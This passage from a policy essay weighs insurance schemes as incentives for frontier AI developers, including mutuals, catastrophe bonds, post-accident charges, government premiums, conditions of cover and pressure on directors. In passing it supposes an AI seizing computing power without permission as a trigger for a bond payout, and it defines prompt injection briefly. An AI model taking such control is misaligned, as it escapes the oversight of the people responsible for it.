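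His first choice is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which can charge less in the long run because it returns its surplus to them. If each of the five developers paid $200 million, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year and expect to spend $400 million on claims and $100 million on expenses. If it eventually returned the rest, the average cost would be about $100 million per developer. The developers would also have to supply the mutual's capital, which would offset part of this saving. If each put in $700 million, the mutual would have $3.5 billion, enough to pay one $2 billion claim in full but not two.

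A mutual could charge a lower premium and still reward safety just as much. A developer that halved its risk would save the mutual $40 million a year in expected claims. If the mutual passed all of that on to the developer, the discount would be as large as on the $200 million policy. The developer would get only $8 million if the mutual shared the saving equally among its members.

Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals, partly because the members watch one another. Members of the nuclear industry's mutual also have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. According to Trout, when one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

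Competition between AI developers is the main objection to a mutual. Trout suggests that developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators do, but Anthropic might not want an engineer from OpenAI inspecting its next model. Nuclear operators had less to fear from one another because they weren't racing to release new products. Developers who owned a mutual would also share an interest in keeping its standards and premiums low.

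If the developers won't cooperate, Trout would have the government form a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers must join. He expects the pool to cost substantially more than a mutual. If it had to hold the full $2 billion as capital for each policy, the premium would rise to the $330 million calculated earlier, $130 million more than in the running example. The expected loss would still be $80 million, so a developer that halved its risk would get only the same $40 million discount as in that example. Trout himself objects that the pool would probably invest less in preventing accidents than a mutual would. He values it partly as a threat that might persuade developers to set up the mutual.

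Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors instead of insurers. Under Reti and Weil's proposal (AI Frontiers, January 2026), each developer would pay a basic rate plus a surcharge based on its score in an independent index of safety practices.

Each of five developers would at first pay only about $10 million a year, but Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion of cover within years. At the same rates of 10–14%, each developer would then pay $60 million to $140 million a year. Investors are paid a multiple of the expected loss, so halving the risk would halve the whole payment. A developer could therefore save more by reducing risk under a bond than under an ordinary policy of the same price.

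Writing a bond that pays out after the right events would be hard. If investors lose their money only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI taking control of a certain amount of computing power without permission, would be faster, but the payout might not match the harm. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry pass some total, but each developer would then gain less from its own caution. Reti and Weil suggest combining methods, for example by setting money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

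Investors would also lose their money at a time when their AI shares were probably falling, whereas a hurricane usually has little effect on the stock market, so they might demand more than 14%. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They add that if the bonds failed to sell, the risk would seem to be higher than developers assume. But the bonds could just as easily fail to sell because investors dislike a risk they can't estimate.

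The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 spreads the cost of a nuclear accident in layers. Each operator has its own insurance. If the damage exceeds that coverage, all the operators pay a charge after the accident, with the federal government as a backstop. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues have outlined a version for AI with about $500 million of private insurance per developer and a shared fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS considers Price–Anderson a better model than the federal scheme for terrorism insurance.

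If the shared fund were $20 billion, each of five developers would owe $4 billion after an accident that used it up. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, with each developer contributing equally to the risk, each would have an expected charge of $40 million a year. A developer that halved its own share of the risk would lower its expected charge by only $4 million but would save the other four a total of $16 million. This gives developers a stronger reason to watch one another than to improve their own conduct.

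Because nobody pays the charge until after an accident, an overconfident developer would ignore it, and so might a manager who expected to leave within five years. A serious AI accident could also frighten investors away from the whole industry, making it hard for all five developers to raise $4 billion at once. CSIS adds that nuclear accidents happen at one of about a hundred known sites under a single regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies with no regulator in common.

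A government insurer could charge premiums to cover disasters that no private company will cover. Trout compares such a premium to a tax on harm to others, and says the government could spend the money on safety. He acknowledges that for risks of human extinction, the purpose wouldn't really be insurance.

Because a government doesn't have to hold capital or attract investors, it could set the premium equal to the expected harm. At a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, that is $10 billion a year for the industry, or $2 billion for each of five equally dangerous developers. A developer that halved its own risk would save $1 billion a year, more than the highest cost estimate for any of the 2026 slowdowns. At a 0.1% chance, each developer's premium would be $200 million and the saving would be $100 million.

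The main objection is that officials would have to choose the probability, which nobody can settle, and developers would lobby for a low one. Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help. A premium that is too low, or that ignores conduct, could make matters worse. He expects poor results from funds like the American oil spill fund, because most of its money comes from a fixed tax on each barrel, which is the same for careful and careless companies.

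All the payments and savings in the table are calculated from the assumptions above, with a 20% discount for the ordinary insurance policies.

| Remedy | Cover | Yearly payment per developer | Yearly saving from halving its own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate, if insurers will sell | $2 billion each | $120 million–$200 million | $24 million–$40 million |
| Industry-owned mutual | $2 billion each | About $100 million after refunds, plus a share of the capital | $40 million |
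| Compulsory insurers' pool | $2 billion each | $330 million | $40 million |
| Catastrophe bonds, at first | $350 million–$500 million in total | $10 million | $5 million |
| Catastrophe bonds, if the market grows | $3 billion–$5 billion in total | $60 million–$140 million | $30 million–$70 million |
| Charges after an accident | $500 million each, then a shared $20 billion | $30 million–$50 million, plus $4 billion after a major accident | $10 million–$14 million |
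| Government premium | A $1 trillion disaster | $200 million–$2 billion | $100 million–$1 billion |

Only the government premium could reach about $1 billion a year, the level at which the discount starts to pay for short pauses. The private schemes could support premiums roughly as large as the one in the running example, and the most expensive of them would reward safety no more than the mutual would.

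Developers could form a mutual or issue bonds without a new law, but an overconfident developer would be unlikely to join. The other schemes need legislation, and the federal government has been moving away from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking states from regulating AI. The agreement he signed with technology companies in September 2026 is voluntary and 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told reporters that the agreement was no substitute for "hard law".

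### Requiring safeguards

An insurer that doesn't know what a safeguard is worth can still refuse to sell a policy to a customer that lacks it. Trout makes this point in reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, using the example of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Many cyber insurers made it a condition of cover. An AI insurer could also insist on protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

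Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, are more critical, writing that insurers struggled to check whether customers had installed the required protections properly. For example, they write, a company might truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication but forget to turn it on for some old accounts. Both sources may be right, since a safeguard can become common and still leave gaps that an attacker can find.

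A condition of coverage can create a stronger incentive than a discount. If the insurer could refuse to pay because the developer had dropped a required safeguard, dropping it would put the entire $2 billion payout at risk. With a 4% yearly chance of an accident, the expected loss would be $80 million a year, twice the discount. If the insurer would discover the breach only half the time, the expected loss would be $40 million a year, equal to the discount.

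Insurers are already collecting the documents they would need to enforce such conditions. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that insurers ask AI companies for evaluation results, records of bias tests and rules for human oversight. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, describes how the answers can become promises that an insurer later uses to deny a claim. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise as little as possible. If a developer couldn't pay without its insurer, a denied claim would leave the victims without compensation.

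Regular checks would let an insurer find a missing safeguard before an accident. According to CSIS, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires its AIUC-1 certificate for cover and requires outside tests every three months. Connecticut plans to license up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems in a trial that begins in July 2027. CSIS recommends this approach nationally, though its paper was sponsored by Fathom, the non-profit that developed the approach.

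A developer will accept a condition only if it wants the policy enough to bear the cost. A company will turn on multi-factor authentication to keep its cyber cover because doing so is cheap. But a six-week delay costs at least $122 million by the earlier estimates, and a solvent developer that is already $120 million a year better off without the policy won't accept that delay to get it. Competition also weakens conditions, since the developer can look for an insurer that asks for less. Requiring developers to buy cover from a single insurer would solve both problems.

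### Refusing cover

CSIS gives two examples of how powerful a refusal to insure can be. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly every major oil port requires this insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. On March 5, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, tankers lost their war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz, which made using the strait too great a financial risk for shipowners. The 2012 example is better evidence, because in 2026 Iranian missiles, drones and mines also gave shipowners a strong reason to avoid the strait.

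In 2012, the refusal worked because ports checked for insurance. Frontier AI developers face no equivalent check, so an uninsured developer can still train its next model, release it and collect the revenue.

Large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have shown that they can operate without enough insurance. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of claims that its social networks were addictive, according to CSIS, but Meta kept running the networks.

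If insurance were mandatory, an insurer's refusal to cover a developer would be much more serious. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would lose about $1.3 billion of revenue for every week it couldn't sell its models, 32 times the yearly discount. But an insurer might hesitate to use this power against one of only five customers, and a government that wanted to win a race with China might not allow it. CSIS is also uncomfortable with leaving public safety to companies that answer only to their owners and aren't obliged to weigh the public interest.

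### Customers, lenders and directors

An insurer's refusal to cover a developer may have more effect on the people the developer depends on. Businesses routinely turn away suppliers that can't prove they have insurance, and Trout says that developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies. But those policies mostly don't cover catastrophes, so a developer can satisfy its customers without insuring against them.

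Customers also need insurance for their own use of AI, and some insurers want to stop providing it. Many of the 2,369 exclusions that insurers had filed by mid-2026 follow standard wording introduced that January. The main version excludes from general liability policies any injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). State regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions by April, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover for a claim because someone alleged that AI was used.

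If such exclusions made customers buy 1% less from Anthropic, its revenue would fall by about $678 million a year. If half of that would have been profit, as assumed before, Anthropic would lose about $339 million in profit, more than eight times the $40 million discount. But a customer with a general AI exclusion loses cover for AI-related claims whichever model it uses, so the exclusion would reduce the use of AI without rewarding the safest developer.

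An exclusion that didn't apply to certified models would be more useful. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to restore cover, or charge less, for AI systems that an independent body has verified. A developer without the certificate would lose customers to one that had it, and that could cost the developer far more than any premium. The certificate would have to be based on tests that measure safety accurately, and a test of how a chatbot handles customers' data wouldn't show whether the chatbot could help someone start an epidemic.

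This pressure is still mostly potential. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers have made only limited use of AI exclusions so far, and AIG says it has no plans to apply the ones it has filed. Leading cyber insurers have instead added wording that explicitly covers AI, although a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose exclusions, it will recommend that clients look elsewhere, according to the Hindustan Times. Customers also have few frontier developers to choose from, and CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from these developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

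Lenders could also require insurance, but they would affect safety only if they insisted on cover for the harm that models cause. A bank that finances a data centre mainly wants the building covered for fire and flood, and the price of that cover doesn't depend on what the models inside it do. A developer that raises most of its money by selling shares could avoid a lender's requirement to insure against harm from its models.

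Directors have more to lose personally, and Help Net Security calls directors' and officers' insurance essential for AI companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's new AI task force, suggested that this insurance could strengthen the voluntary agreement of September 2026, under which leading developers are supposed to set up internal teams to monitor their own work. According to the Hindustan Times, Sacks wrote that if such a team reported a safety problem, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the executives.

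The threat of losing directors' liability cover could influence a chief executive who wouldn't notice a $40 million discount. The company can often promise to pay its directors' legal costs and damages itself, but American law limits that for some claims, such as those that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. But the threat works only if the policy covers AI claims in the first place. Some insurers have sought approval for directors' policies that exclude every claim related to AI, and an executive with such a policy would have no cover for those claims however carefully the company behaved.

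Sacks's idea could also discourage the reports it relies on. If executives might lose their insurance because of a written warning, they would have a reason to prevent anyone from writing one, much as lawyers in cyber cases sometimes kept investigators from putting their findings in writing. An insurer could reduce this risk by promising to cover executives who report a problem and act on it, and denying cover only to those who hide or ignore one.
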